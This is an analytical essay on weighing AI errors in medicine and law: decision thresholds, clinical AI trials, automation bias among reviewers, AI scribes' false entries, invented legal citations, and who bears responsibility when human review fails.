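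Reviewers probably differ a lot in how many errors they catch. Taylor and colleagues found that the average share of AI-written words a doctor at Davis changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41% of those using scribes corrected nearly all their notes, while 16% corrected a tenth of them or fewer. Some of this variation is taste in wording. But suppose half the notes belong to doctors who catch 99% of significant errors and half to doctors who catch 61%. The average is still 80%, but the second group misses about 103 of the 106 remaining errors.

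The calculation also needs the catch rate for serious errors, which may be lower than the rate for all errors. A doctor can notice a wrong drug because its name is on the page. But one Davis draft left out a patient's remarks about weight loss and fatigue, and nothing in the text would have alerted a reader who had forgotten the conversation. The doctor graded that omission 4 out of 5 for potential harm.

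Severity depends partly on whether somebody can undo the damage. A doctor can delete a false allergy but can't undo a death that followed from it. Suppose an error does 1 unit of harm if somebody reverses it in time and 10 units if nobody can. If 90% of the 106 errors are reversible, the total harm is 106 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10), or about 201 units. If only 10% are reversible, it is about 965. The units are invented, but the same error rate could plausibly be tolerable in a draft letter and reckless in an order for surgery. Even a reversible error does harm. Hannah Payne, for example, lost months to an order that cited invented cases.

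### When to act on an uncertain answer

Expected harm also gives a rule for deciding whether to act on an AI's answer. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, C1 the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, and C2 the cost of not acting on it if it is right. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C2. Acting is better when

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

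which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If wrongly acting and wrongly not acting are equally harmful, the threshold for acting is 50%. If wrongly acting is three times as harmful, the threshold is 75%, as in the scoring scheme of Kalai and colleagues.

The best-known example of treating one kind of error as worse than another comes from criminal law. William Blackstone, an 18th-century English jurist, thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2020) observes that American courts avoid defining reasonable doubt but readily endorse numerical ratios like Blackstone's. It proposes defining reasonable doubt as the standard that minimises the total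 expected harm to society from false convictions and false acquittals, which is the rule above applied to trials.

*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) points out that a 91% threshold for conviction doesn't guarantee ten false acquittals for every false conviction. If 1,000 defendants each had a 95% probability of guilt, a jury using the threshold would convict them all, including about 50 innocent people, and there would be no false acquittals. So the rule can be right for each decision and still produce errors far from Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio.

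The number ten is also open to dispute. Benjamin Franklin preferred a hundred, which raises the threshold to 99%. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) challenges the whole principle. It argues that the principle became prominent mainly because death was the only penalty for many crimes, and that this history is not a compelling reason to keep it. If that is right, the original ratio depended largely on the penalty being irreversible, and a decision that a court can easily reverse may need a lower threshold.

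Emergency triage usually calls for a very low threshold for sending someone to hospital. Suppose that sending a healthy person to hospital does 1 unit of harm and sending a person with a real emergency home does 20. An AI system should then recommend the hospital whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1/21, or about 5%. Telling someone "this is probably nothing" can therefore be accurate and still be bad advice. Some of the under-triage in the test of OpenAI's health service may have come from a threshold that was too high rather than from poor medical knowledge, though the test couldn't separate the two.

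The rule assumes that a person can only act or not act, but often they can also check. Suppose a citation has a 99% chance of being genuine, filing a fake one would take a lawyer 1,000 minutes to deal with, and looking it up takes five minutes. Filing without checking would lose the lawyer ten minutes on average, so the lawyer should look it up, even though 99% is well above most thresholds.

### Inductive risk

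Someone has to choose C1 and C2, and evidence alone can't settle how much worse one mistake is than another. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. To accept or reject a hypothesis, they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

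The same reasoning applies to smaller choices within a study. A toxicologist who examines tissue from animals exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, has to classify borderline samples. Calling them all cancerous raises the chance that regulators will restrict a chemical unnecessarily, and calling them all harmless raises the chance that people will be exposed to a dangerous one.

Critics reply that scientists can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to live with it. *Epistemic Virtues*, a chapter on how evidence supports theories, denies that Rudner established his conclusion. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* accepts that the original argument had weaknesses but rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments, because they have to put their results into a form that policymakers can use.

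Steele's version fits AI systems better than the reply does, because a scribe or chatbot usually writes sentences without probabilities. When a recording is unclear, a scribe could write "allergic to aspirin" or "answer inaudible", and the developer's design determines how much uncertainty is enough for the second. The developer therefore makes a judgement about how serious the possible errors are relative to each other, whether or not anyone at the company thinks of it that way. Showing probabilities would leave some of that judgement to the doctor, but a doctor with 20 patients to see may have no time to use them.

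Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, made these choices for its tool AI Consult. Most of its patients are treated by clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. During the visit, AI Consult sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Staff must open a red alert before they can continue. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda set the thresholds. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert because so much of the diagnosis depends on them. In early testing, alerts about gaps in the patient's history were reasonable but too frequent, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. A false alarm takes only seconds to read, but clinicians who see too many may start to ignore the real ones.

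### The argument from fewer errors

People also make mistakes, and some advocates of AI think this settles whether to use it. Their argument has roughly these steps:

- On some task, an AI system makes fewer errors than the people who would otherwise do it.
- It keeps this advantage in real use.
- Its errors are no harder to catch and no more damaging than theirs.
- The option with the least expected harm is the one we ought to choose.
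- So we ought to use the AI system for that task.

The best evidence that AI makes fewer errors than people comes from diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that can ask for more information and order tests before it commits to a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors working on the cases alone got 36% right with reference materials and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system got 80% right and the doctors got 47%.

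The gap on the emergency cases matters more for ordinary medicine, because a journal selects puzzling cases that most doctors would miss. However, all the cases were simulations, and real patients forget things, contradict themselves and get worse while they wait for a result. Microsoft also did not compare its system with teams of specialists, who would normally handle the hardest cases. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

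In an earlier study, researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of real emergency patients and graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026). Across the study's experiments, the model matched and often beat the doctors. The patients had already been treated, so its answers could not affect them. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a less favourable result from the same month. The models Arya Rao and colleagues tested were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions a doctor should consider first. A doctor needs that list early in a consultation, when overlooking a dangerous possibility can do the most damage.

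Evidence from working clinics is rarer. In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in a study covering 39,849 visits. Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimate that the tool prevents one treatment error in about every 14 visits, which implies errors in roughly 57% of visits without it and 49% with it. Both rates are very high, partly because the raters were strict. Two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (Fleiss' kappa, which is read like Cohen's, was between 0.22 and 0.29).

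OpenAI paid for the study, chose the raters and helped with the analysis. A bigger problem is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more complete notes, so some of the improvement could be in the writing rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

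*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that measured patient outcomes directly. It randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics (one clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group), and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. That estimate was not significant either, and the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

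The notes improved again, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but the researchers found no improvement in antibiotic use or the treatment of high blood pressure. The outcome measure may miss some benefits, because many patients recover in two weeks whatever the clinician does. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which she said she would have missed on any other day. Catching one such case matters enormously to the child but hardly changes the average. Clinicians also followed the tool's advice in full for only 195 of the 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed, which limits what even perfect advice could achieve. The experts judged the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 of the 1,000 alerts.

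People may still take better notes than AI scribes. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* (2026) reports on a comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases. Thirty raters, who did not know who had written the notes, preferred the human ones. TechTarget adds that the scribes were less consistent than people when there was background noise, a face mask or a non-native speaker of English. But *For the record*, a review of the research on scribes, finds the evidence mixed, with reviewers often preferring AI notes for their organisation and thoroughness.

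| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes, on Microsoft's study | AI system and individual doctors, simulated complex cases | 83% and 36% right |
| Korom and colleagues | Clinicians with and without AI, real visits | 13% fewer treatment errors with AI |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinicians with and without AI, real patients | Treatment failure 2.2% and 2.0%; no significant difference |
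| EMJ | AI scribes and human note-takers, five standard cases | Better notes from people |

The two Penda studies tested clinicians who used AI, so they support giving clinicians a second check but provide no evidence for replacing them. The simulated cases provide weak evidence for replacing clinicians. Even when a model does well on its own, the people who use it may not, as Bean and colleagues found.

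### How a system with fewer errors can do more harm

A model tends to repeat its errors. Suppose two doctors each misdiagnose a certain condition 10% of the time, independently. A patient who sees both gets two wrong answers 1% of the time. If both doctors instead rely on the same model, which is wrong about 8% of these patients and always makes the same mistake, 8% of patients leave with the wrong diagnosis. The second opinion is worthless, even though the model is more accurate than either doctor. The contrast would be smaller in practice, because real doctors learn from the same textbooks and are not fully independent. But a developer who finds a repeated error can correct it for every user at once, as OpenAI did with most of Whisper's hallucinations, whereas thousands of doctors have to correct a shared error individually.

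*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that errors can also be harder to spot in text that is often indistinguishable from an expert's. Suppose people make significant errors in 8% of notes and a reviewer catches 90% of these, leaving 80 bad notes in 10,000. The AI scribe in the earlier example makes errors in only 5.3% of notes, but if the reviewer catches 80% of these, 106 bad notes remain.

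This example may be unfair to the AI, however, because often nobody reviews a note that a doctor writes, and without review all 800 of the human errors would remain. Human notes also leave things out, and *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes omissions as particularly common in existing intensive-care documentation. The fair comparison is between the whole process with AI, including whatever checking really happens, and the whole process without it. Almost no study of scribes does this.

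### People with no doctor or lawyer

The comparison changes for people who would otherwise get no help. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, as Agweyu and colleagues note. A chatbot that is worse than a good doctor could still be better than no help, and requiring it to match a specialist in a rich country could leave people without any. The same goes for a tenant facing eviction who can't afford a lawyer.

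This is probably the strongest case for tolerating some errors, but "better than nothing" still needs evidence. The man who replaced his table salt with bromide would have been better off without the advice. A person who files a brief full of invented cases can end up paying the other side's costs, and would have done better with a plain account of the facts. People without professional help are also the least likely to have someone to catch an error, so C1 and C2 are both high for them.

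Access to care alone may not save many lives. Agweyu and colleagues report that about 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system, so the quality of care matters at least as much as access. The Penda trial doesn't show how AI would affect people with no clinician, because everyone in it saw one.

Some people object that this argument leads to a system where the rich see doctors while the poor get chatbots. That would be unfair, but withholding a tool that helps the poor would leave them worse off without benefiting anyone else. The objection is much stronger against a government or insurer that could pay for more clinicians but uses the chatbot as a reason not to.

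### Harm and wrong

The argument from fewer errors also assumes that only expected harm counts. One reason to doubt this is that people can be wronged without being harmed. Harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, while wronging them means violating a claim they have on you. The reverse is also possible: a careful doctor whose patient has an unforeseeable reaction to a drug harms the patient without wronging them.

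Invented law can wrong a person even when it doesn't change the outcome of her case. Suppose a court cites cases that don't exist when it refuses a prisoner a new trial, as in *Payne v. State*, but any competent judge would have refused it on the real cases too. Apart from the delay, the prisoner is no worse off. But the court still failed to give her the decision it owed her, one based on law, with reasons she could check and contest.

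Someone who thinks that only consequences matter can explain most of this, because courts that tolerate invented law will reach wrong verdicts in other cases and lose people's trust. But suppose a judge secretly tosses a coin, happens to reach the correct verdict and then retires, so that nobody finds out. Most lawyers would say that the defendant still has a complaint, and if she does, fair procedure has some value besides its results. People who disagree should still want courts to act as if she did, because nobody can tell in advance which invented citations will be harmless.

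Procedural fairness usually includes notice of the case against you, a chance to answer it, an impartial decision-maker and honest reasons. Kémy Adé's refusal letter gave reasons, but they described someone else's work, so she had no chance to answer any real case for refusing her. An AI system that made correct decisions could fail in the same way if it wrote plausible explanations that had nothing to do with them.

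### Who bears the errors

Expected harm also doesn't measure how errors are distributed among people. Suppose two scribes each make 100 equally serious errors in the notes of 10,000 patients. With the first scribe, every patient has a 1% chance of an error. With the second, all the errors fall within one group of 1,000 patients, who each have a 10% chance, and the other 9,000 patients have no risk. The total harm is the same, and a test of only the overall error rate would rate both scribes equally good.

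Concentrated errors can add up over time. A patient with a 1% chance of an error at each visit has about a 5% chance of at least one false entry after five visits, while a patient with a 10% chance at each visit has about a 41% chance. One mistake may also make the next more believable. So the assumption of equal total harm will often fail, because concentrated errors will do more harm.

Even if the totals were equal, it would matter who the 1,000 patients are and whether they share in the benefits. If they have a speech disorder, like the people for whom Whisper hallucinated more often, they are harmed by a tool that saves time on everyone else. They could reasonably ask why the clinic bought it without testing it on people like them. Other patterns are harder to judge. In the British survey, 35% of the doctors using scribes found more errors with patients who had complex medical histories,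 and 38% when several patients or carers were in the room. Longer and more complicated conversations are harder for anyone to summarise, so a higher error rate doesn't show that the software treats these patients unfairly. But errors are also likely to be most dangerous for these patients, which is a reason to spend more time checking their notes.

Equal error rates are a poor goal in themselves. A clinic could achieve them by making the scribe worse for the other 9,000 patients, which would help nobody. The sensible aim is to reduce errors for the patients who have the most, even if the total rises slightly. How much of a rise to accept is a value judgement, like the choice of C1 and C2.

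### The patient's word against the record

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for a wrong done to someone as a source of knowledge. One form is testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credit because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. Her best-known example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird* that disbelieves Tom Robinson's truthful testimony because he is Black.

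Suppose a new doctor asks a patient like Rebecca Green, whose specialist's letter falsely mentioned psychedelic mushrooms, about her drug use. She says that she has never taken mushrooms, but the doctor believes the letter. If the doctor's reason is that people who use drugs lie about it, this is close to Fricker's case, though, oddly, the false record put the patient in the distrusted group. If the doctor's reason is that medical letters are usually accurate, there is no prejudice, and on Fricker's account the doctor has made an innocent mistake. In both cases, the doctor doesn't treat the patient as a reliable source about her own life.

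A scribe might give the doctor an advantage in this contest. In Rabotin's small test with interpreters, both scribes passed on a far larger share of the mistakes in the patient's words than of those in the clinician's. If the pattern holds, the record will misreport patients more often than doctors, and will then count as evidence against patients who object.

There are two views on whether harm from AI output can be an injustice when nobody is prejudiced. One is that it can't, because without a person at fault there is only bad luck, and calling that injustice weakens an accusation that ought to be serious. The other is that rules can be unjust even when everyone applies them in good faith. For example, a hospital might require staff to treat the signed record as correct unless the patient can prove otherwise. Patients with aphasia get more false entries and find it harder to dispute them,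 so the rule would repeatedly discredit them even if no member of staff thought less of them.

The second answer seems better for cases like this, provided that the hospital could have known about the pattern and could change the rule. A random error that a doctor corrects when the patient points it out is a misfortune, but keeping the rule after learning whom it discredits is an injustice, even if everyone involved is kind. Staff can remedy this with fairly little effort by marking which entries came from a scribe, recording the patient's disagreement beside them, and no longer treating a machine's draft as independent evidence.

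### Four principles and one AI scribe

The American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress organise medical ethics around four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. A clinic deciding whether to use an AI scribe for all its patients could apply these principles.

Beneficence is a reason to use an AI scribe if it gives doctors more time or attention for patients, but the gain may be small. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* found no significant difference between doctors with and without scribes in the time they spent on electronic records outside working hours. Doctors who used a scribe for more than half their visits saved more documentation time, but only 32% used it that often. Doctors with scribes brought in an extra $167 a month on average from seeing more patients,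 a clearer benefit to the clinic than to any one patient.

Non-maleficence counts against entries like those *Beyond human ears* lists, such as diagnoses nobody made and examinations that never took place. Autonomy requires that patients be able to refuse the recording and see what the scribe wrote. Green agreed to have her appointment transcribed, but nobody can meaningfully agree to a false statement about themselves. Justice requires the clinic to find out which patients' notes contain the most errors.

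These demands conflict. A doctor who replayed every consultation would catch most of the errors but lose more time than the scribe had saved, so non-maleficence conflicts with beneficence. Keeping the recordings would let the clinic investigate a disputed note, but some patients will want them deleted. If the scribe makes more errors with patients who have aphasia, switching it off for them protects them from those errors but also denies them any extra attention that other patients get from a doctor who isn't typing. Letting these patients choose would respect their autonomy, but they could choose well only if the clinic told them the error rate for people like them, which most clinics don't know.

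Beauchamp and Childress do not rank the principles. Each is binding unless it conflicts with another, and then people have to weigh them in the particular case. As critics complain, this leaves the hardest part to intuition, but estimates of expected harm can narrow the disagreement. If a scribe saves each doctor only a few minutes a day, even a handful of serious errors is a lot of harm for so small a benefit. The clinic could then ask doctors to spend those minutes checking the drugs, the allergies and the treatment plan in each note, and accept clumsy wording in the rest.

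## Whether human review makes the reviewer responsible

Organisations that use AI often answer worries about its errors by saying that a professional checks the output. Kémy Adé's refusal letter, for example, said that an officer had verified the generated content. Behind this answer is an argument about responsibility:

- A professional must check AI output before anyone relies on it.
- The professional can check it.
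- Whoever can prevent an error and does not is responsible for it.
- So the professional is responsible for the errors that get through.

The argument that human review makes the reviewer responsible fits a lawyer who cites a case without looking it up, because the lawyer had a duty to check and an easy way to do it. It fits less well when a doctor signs a note containing a remark nobody made and the recording is already gone, because the doctor also had a duty to check but no easy way to do it.

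### The duty to check

Courts have mostly applied existing duties to the use of AI. Rule 7 of the Supreme Court of Georgia makes parties and their lawyers responsible for checking that filings are truthful and accurate. In the opinion on Hannah Payne's appeal, Land writes that the court has no rule against the responsible use of AI, but that citing a case that doesn't exist or doesn't support the point violates its rules, whatever the source of the citation.

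The justices disagreed about whether the district attorney's responsibility for her staff justified a reprimand. The majority admonished her office because Deborah Leslie had filed the briefs on its behalf. The two dissenters accepted that the district attorney "ultimately bears responsibility" for her staff, but thought that she had to be able to trust them and that her apology and the discipline she had imposed were enough.

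Florida has made the duty more explicit. Under a rule in force since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", according to FindLaw's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*. Signers vouch for the grounds of the document only to the best of their knowledge and belief, but the new clause has no such qualification, so on its face even an honest mistake violates it. The judge must hear the signer before imposing a sanction and can still decide against one. The rule doesn't mention AI, but the court adopted it mainly to replace a patchwork of local orders on disclosing and certifying AI use.

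In Georgia, Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2026) covers proposed orders as well as briefs in one judge's division. The inclusion of proposed orders matters because the false cases in Payne's ruling came from one.

The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Practice notice* (2026), in force since 7 September, requires parties before the tribunal to verify legal principles and citations systematically. If AI wrote or materially changed a document, parties must disclose this in the document and name the person who reviewed the AI content. They must use reliable sources, which do not include AI summaries in a legal database, so they can't meet the duty to verify by asking a second AI.

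A lawyer who uses a specialised AI product must still check its output. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, describes *Hussein*, a 2025 case in Canada's Federal Court. The applicant's lawyer used Visto.ai, a research tool made for immigration lawyers, which produced authorities that did not exist. He did not check them, and he disclosed his use of AI only after the court had asked several times. The court accepted AI as a legitimate tool but held that a human must verify its output, and it found that the lawyer's conduct warranted costs.

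The same court reviews the work of immigration officers, many of whom use Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that displays application data and helps them prepare reasons. The immigration department says that Chinook uses no AI to make decisions. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, explain that officers who use the tool must still consider the whole application. The court won't overturn a refusal just because an officer used software, but it set aside the refusal in *Mehrara* because the officer's reasons didn't address the applicants' detailed evidence. Setting aside a refusal helps the applicants but doesn't decide whether the officer was at fault.

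Doctors have a similar duty. Ontario's medical regulator, the CPSO, tells them in its *Advice to the Profession* (2025) to review all AI-generated information for accuracy and completeness, and holds them ultimately accountable for using the tools. Doctors Manitoba reminds its members that they answer for a note whether they, an AI scribe or a human assistant wrote the first draft.

British regulators also rely on the doctor's check as part of the case for leaving some AI scribes outside medical device regulation. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospitals co-signed by the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, makes users responsible for reviewing and approving what a scribe writes. It also announces that some scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician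 to review.

BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates object to this because it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* adds that suppliers previously had to register a scribe as a medical device to get onto the NHS list. The objection would matter little if doctors reliably found the errors.

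### Whether reviewers find the errors

Automation bias, the habit of checking a machine's output too little, can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists showed a strong version of this effect. The 27 participants rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. These figures probably overstate the effect in a clinic, because users might quickly stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time.

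Training in AI may not remove it either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

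The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below it.

Even a tool that helps on average can cause some of these mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then see an AI's answer with its sources, after which they could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. In the 48 cases where the doctor began with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer 31 times.

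Pathologists did less well in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which compared their estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample before and after AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a threshold that affects treatment 67 times, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. Time pressure didn't make such switches more frequent, but the pathologists' estimates were less accurate when they were hurried.

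These experiments tested advice on a diagnosis or measurement. A trial in a children's emergency department came closer to testing how doctors check a draft document, which is a different task. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 153 children to get discharge documents written the usual way or drafted by an AI model, and analysed 117 of them. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

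A doctor may notice an unsupported addition because they know it never happened, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation replaces something a colleague really wrote. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and either looks normal in a medical record. The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential. But with only 58 AI-assisted records, serious discrepancies could occur in up to about 5% of such records and still not appear in the sample.

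AI scribes make similar errors. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains how a scribe that confuses the speakers can turn a doctor's question into something the patient reported, in a note that still reads naturally. When a patient of Rebecca Andrews, a doctor interviewed by TechTarget, said she could try to eat more meat for protein, the scribe recorded the patient as a vegetarian.

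Review can still improve a draft a good deal. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomised 17 eye doctors in Kyoto to edit AI drafts or write from scratch, using six simulated patient records. Experts who did not know how each document had been produced gave unedited AI discharge summaries 6.0 out of 10, doctors' own summaries 6.9 and edited AI drafts 7.8. For referral letters the scores were 5.3, 6.8 and 8.0. Only one expert rated each case, so the scores may reflect individual taste. The doctors also had the complete record, which a doctor reviewing a scribe's note often lacks.

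### Why a citation is easier to check than a remark

A published court decision remains available, so the lawyer, the opponent or the judge can check a citation to it at any time without relying on memory.

A spoken remark leaves no public record. Immediately after a consultation, the doctor can compare the note with what she remembers. Later she needs the recording, but Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* reports that scribe companies typically delete the audio and transcript within a few weeks or months. UCLA Health keeps them for 14 days, and Microsoft's Dragon Copilot keeps them for up to 90 days. After that only the note remains, with whatever edits the doctor made. If a patient first reads a letter four months after the appointment and disputes a sentence in it, the doctor can't find out whether the patient or the letter is right.

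Keeping only the transcript solves part of the problem. A transcript can show that the scribe invented a diagnosis while writing the note. But if the speech-recognition software inserted the words, the transcript will contain them too, and only the audio can show whether anyone said them.

Officials' decisions can have the same weakness. Karas and Asadi note that in *Mehrara* the court cautioned that systematically deleting material generated by processing tools may not be best practice. If an officer relied on a false summary and the department deleted it, the applicant may be left with reasons that make no sense and no way to show where they came from.

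### The minutes a check takes

AI scribes can save doctors up to two or three minutes per consultation, according to Pharmacy Business. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day in ten-minute appointments and saves 2.5 minutes on each would save 50 minutes a day, minus any time spent checking the output.

| Check | Minutes per note | Minutes per day | Left of the 50 minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick read | 0.5 | 10 | 40 |
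| Comparing drugs, allergies and plan with the transcript | 2.5 | 50 | 0 |
| Replaying the consultation at double speed | 5 | 100 | −50 |

The checking times are guesses, but the one in the middle row is reasonable, and it cancels out all the time the scribe saved. A doctor who bought the scribe to get home earlier has an obvious reason to choose the quick read.

Whether the longer check is worth it depends on

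benefit of checking a note = chance of a serious error × chance that the check finds it × harm prevented

The Davis drafts had a 5.3% rate of significant errors. If a check finds 80% of them, as before, and each error would on average do as much harm as losing 500 minutes, the benefit of checking is 0.053 × 0.8 × 500, or about 21 minutes per note, for 2.5 minutes of work. But most of that benefit goes to patients. If the doctor would bear only a tenth of the harm, through complaints and extra work, checking is worth about 2.1 minutes to her, less than the time it takes, so a purely self-interested doctor would skip it. Most doctors aren't purely self-interested, but a safeguard that requires them to ignore their own interests 20 times a day will be unreliable.

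A more accurate scribe makes this problem worse. When 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, a doctor with 20 patients a day gets one about once a day. If the rate falls to 0.5%, she gets one about every ten working days, and nearly all her checks find nothing. The average benefit of a full check falls to 2 minutes, less than the check takes, so checking every note in full would no longer make sense even for someone who counted all the harm to patients. Concentrating on the riskiest entries would make more sense.

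Measured time savings are less clear than advertised. In the Kyoto trial, which included review time, Takayama and colleagues estimated that editing an AI draft took 59 seconds less than writing by hand for discharge summaries, but 53 seconds more for referral letters. Neither difference was statistically significant. A referral letter took only about three minutes by hand, which left little time to save. Doctors may also misjudge the saving. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot in which the time saved was modest compared with the reduction in effort that doctors perceived.

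Employers can also remove the time for checking. If a clinic books four more patients into the 50 minutes, doctors have to work overtime to do any careful review. Andrews says in TechTarget that the expectation of greater efficiency may increase doctors' workload and leave them less protected time for review.

Lawyers usually have less of an excuse for not checking. At five minutes per citation, checking a brief with 20 citations takes 100 minutes. If AI saved the lawyer a day of research and drafting, checking still leaves most of that time saved.

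### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that the person closest to an automated system often takes the moral and legal blame for failures they could barely control. She called them a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

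One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew stalled the plane. Public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes, but she pointed out that automation had also left them with few chances to practise the skills they suddenly needed.

A doctor with an AI scribe can be in a similar position. Her hospital may have chosen the product, agreed that recordings would be deleted and set the length of appointments. She can't change how the software fills a gap in the audio. But she signs the note, and if it contains an invented allergy, she is the easiest person to blame. In Britain, review by doctors also helps keep some scribes outside medical device regulation, which shifts scrutiny from the product to the doctor.

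This account doesn't excuse lawyers who never opened the cases they cited. They weren't crumple zones, because they were able to check the cases and chose not to. Leslie chose to use the software and could have found the fakes by looking up its citations. The lawyer in *Hussein* may have trusted his tool at first because it was built for immigration lawyers, but he could still have looked up the cases, especially once the court had started asking questions.

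Between these cases are errors that reviewers miss despite trying to find them. If most competent doctors overlook a wrongly expanded abbreviation, one doctor's failure to notice it is weak evidence that she was careless. If she read the note attentively in the time she had, she isn't necessarily at fault for missing what her colleagues would also have missed. This doesn't excuse people who don't check, and lawyers would still be at fault if they all stopped checking citations.

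The doctor who signed the note can still be accountable without deserving blame. She should explain how the error got there as far as she can, correct it and tell anyone who received a copy. She deserves blame only if she had access to the source, enough time and the skill to recognise the error, and still failed to take reasonable care. Holding doctors accountable without blaming them also gives them less reason to hide their mistakes, which makes it easier to learn about the errors that reviewers miss.

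### Patients and people without lawyers

Being able to prevent an error is not enough to make somebody responsible for it. Rebecca Green found the false claim about mushrooms because she read her urologist's letter. If she had skimmed the letter and missed the claim, she would not have been responsible for leaving it uncorrected, because she had no duty to check the urologist's work.

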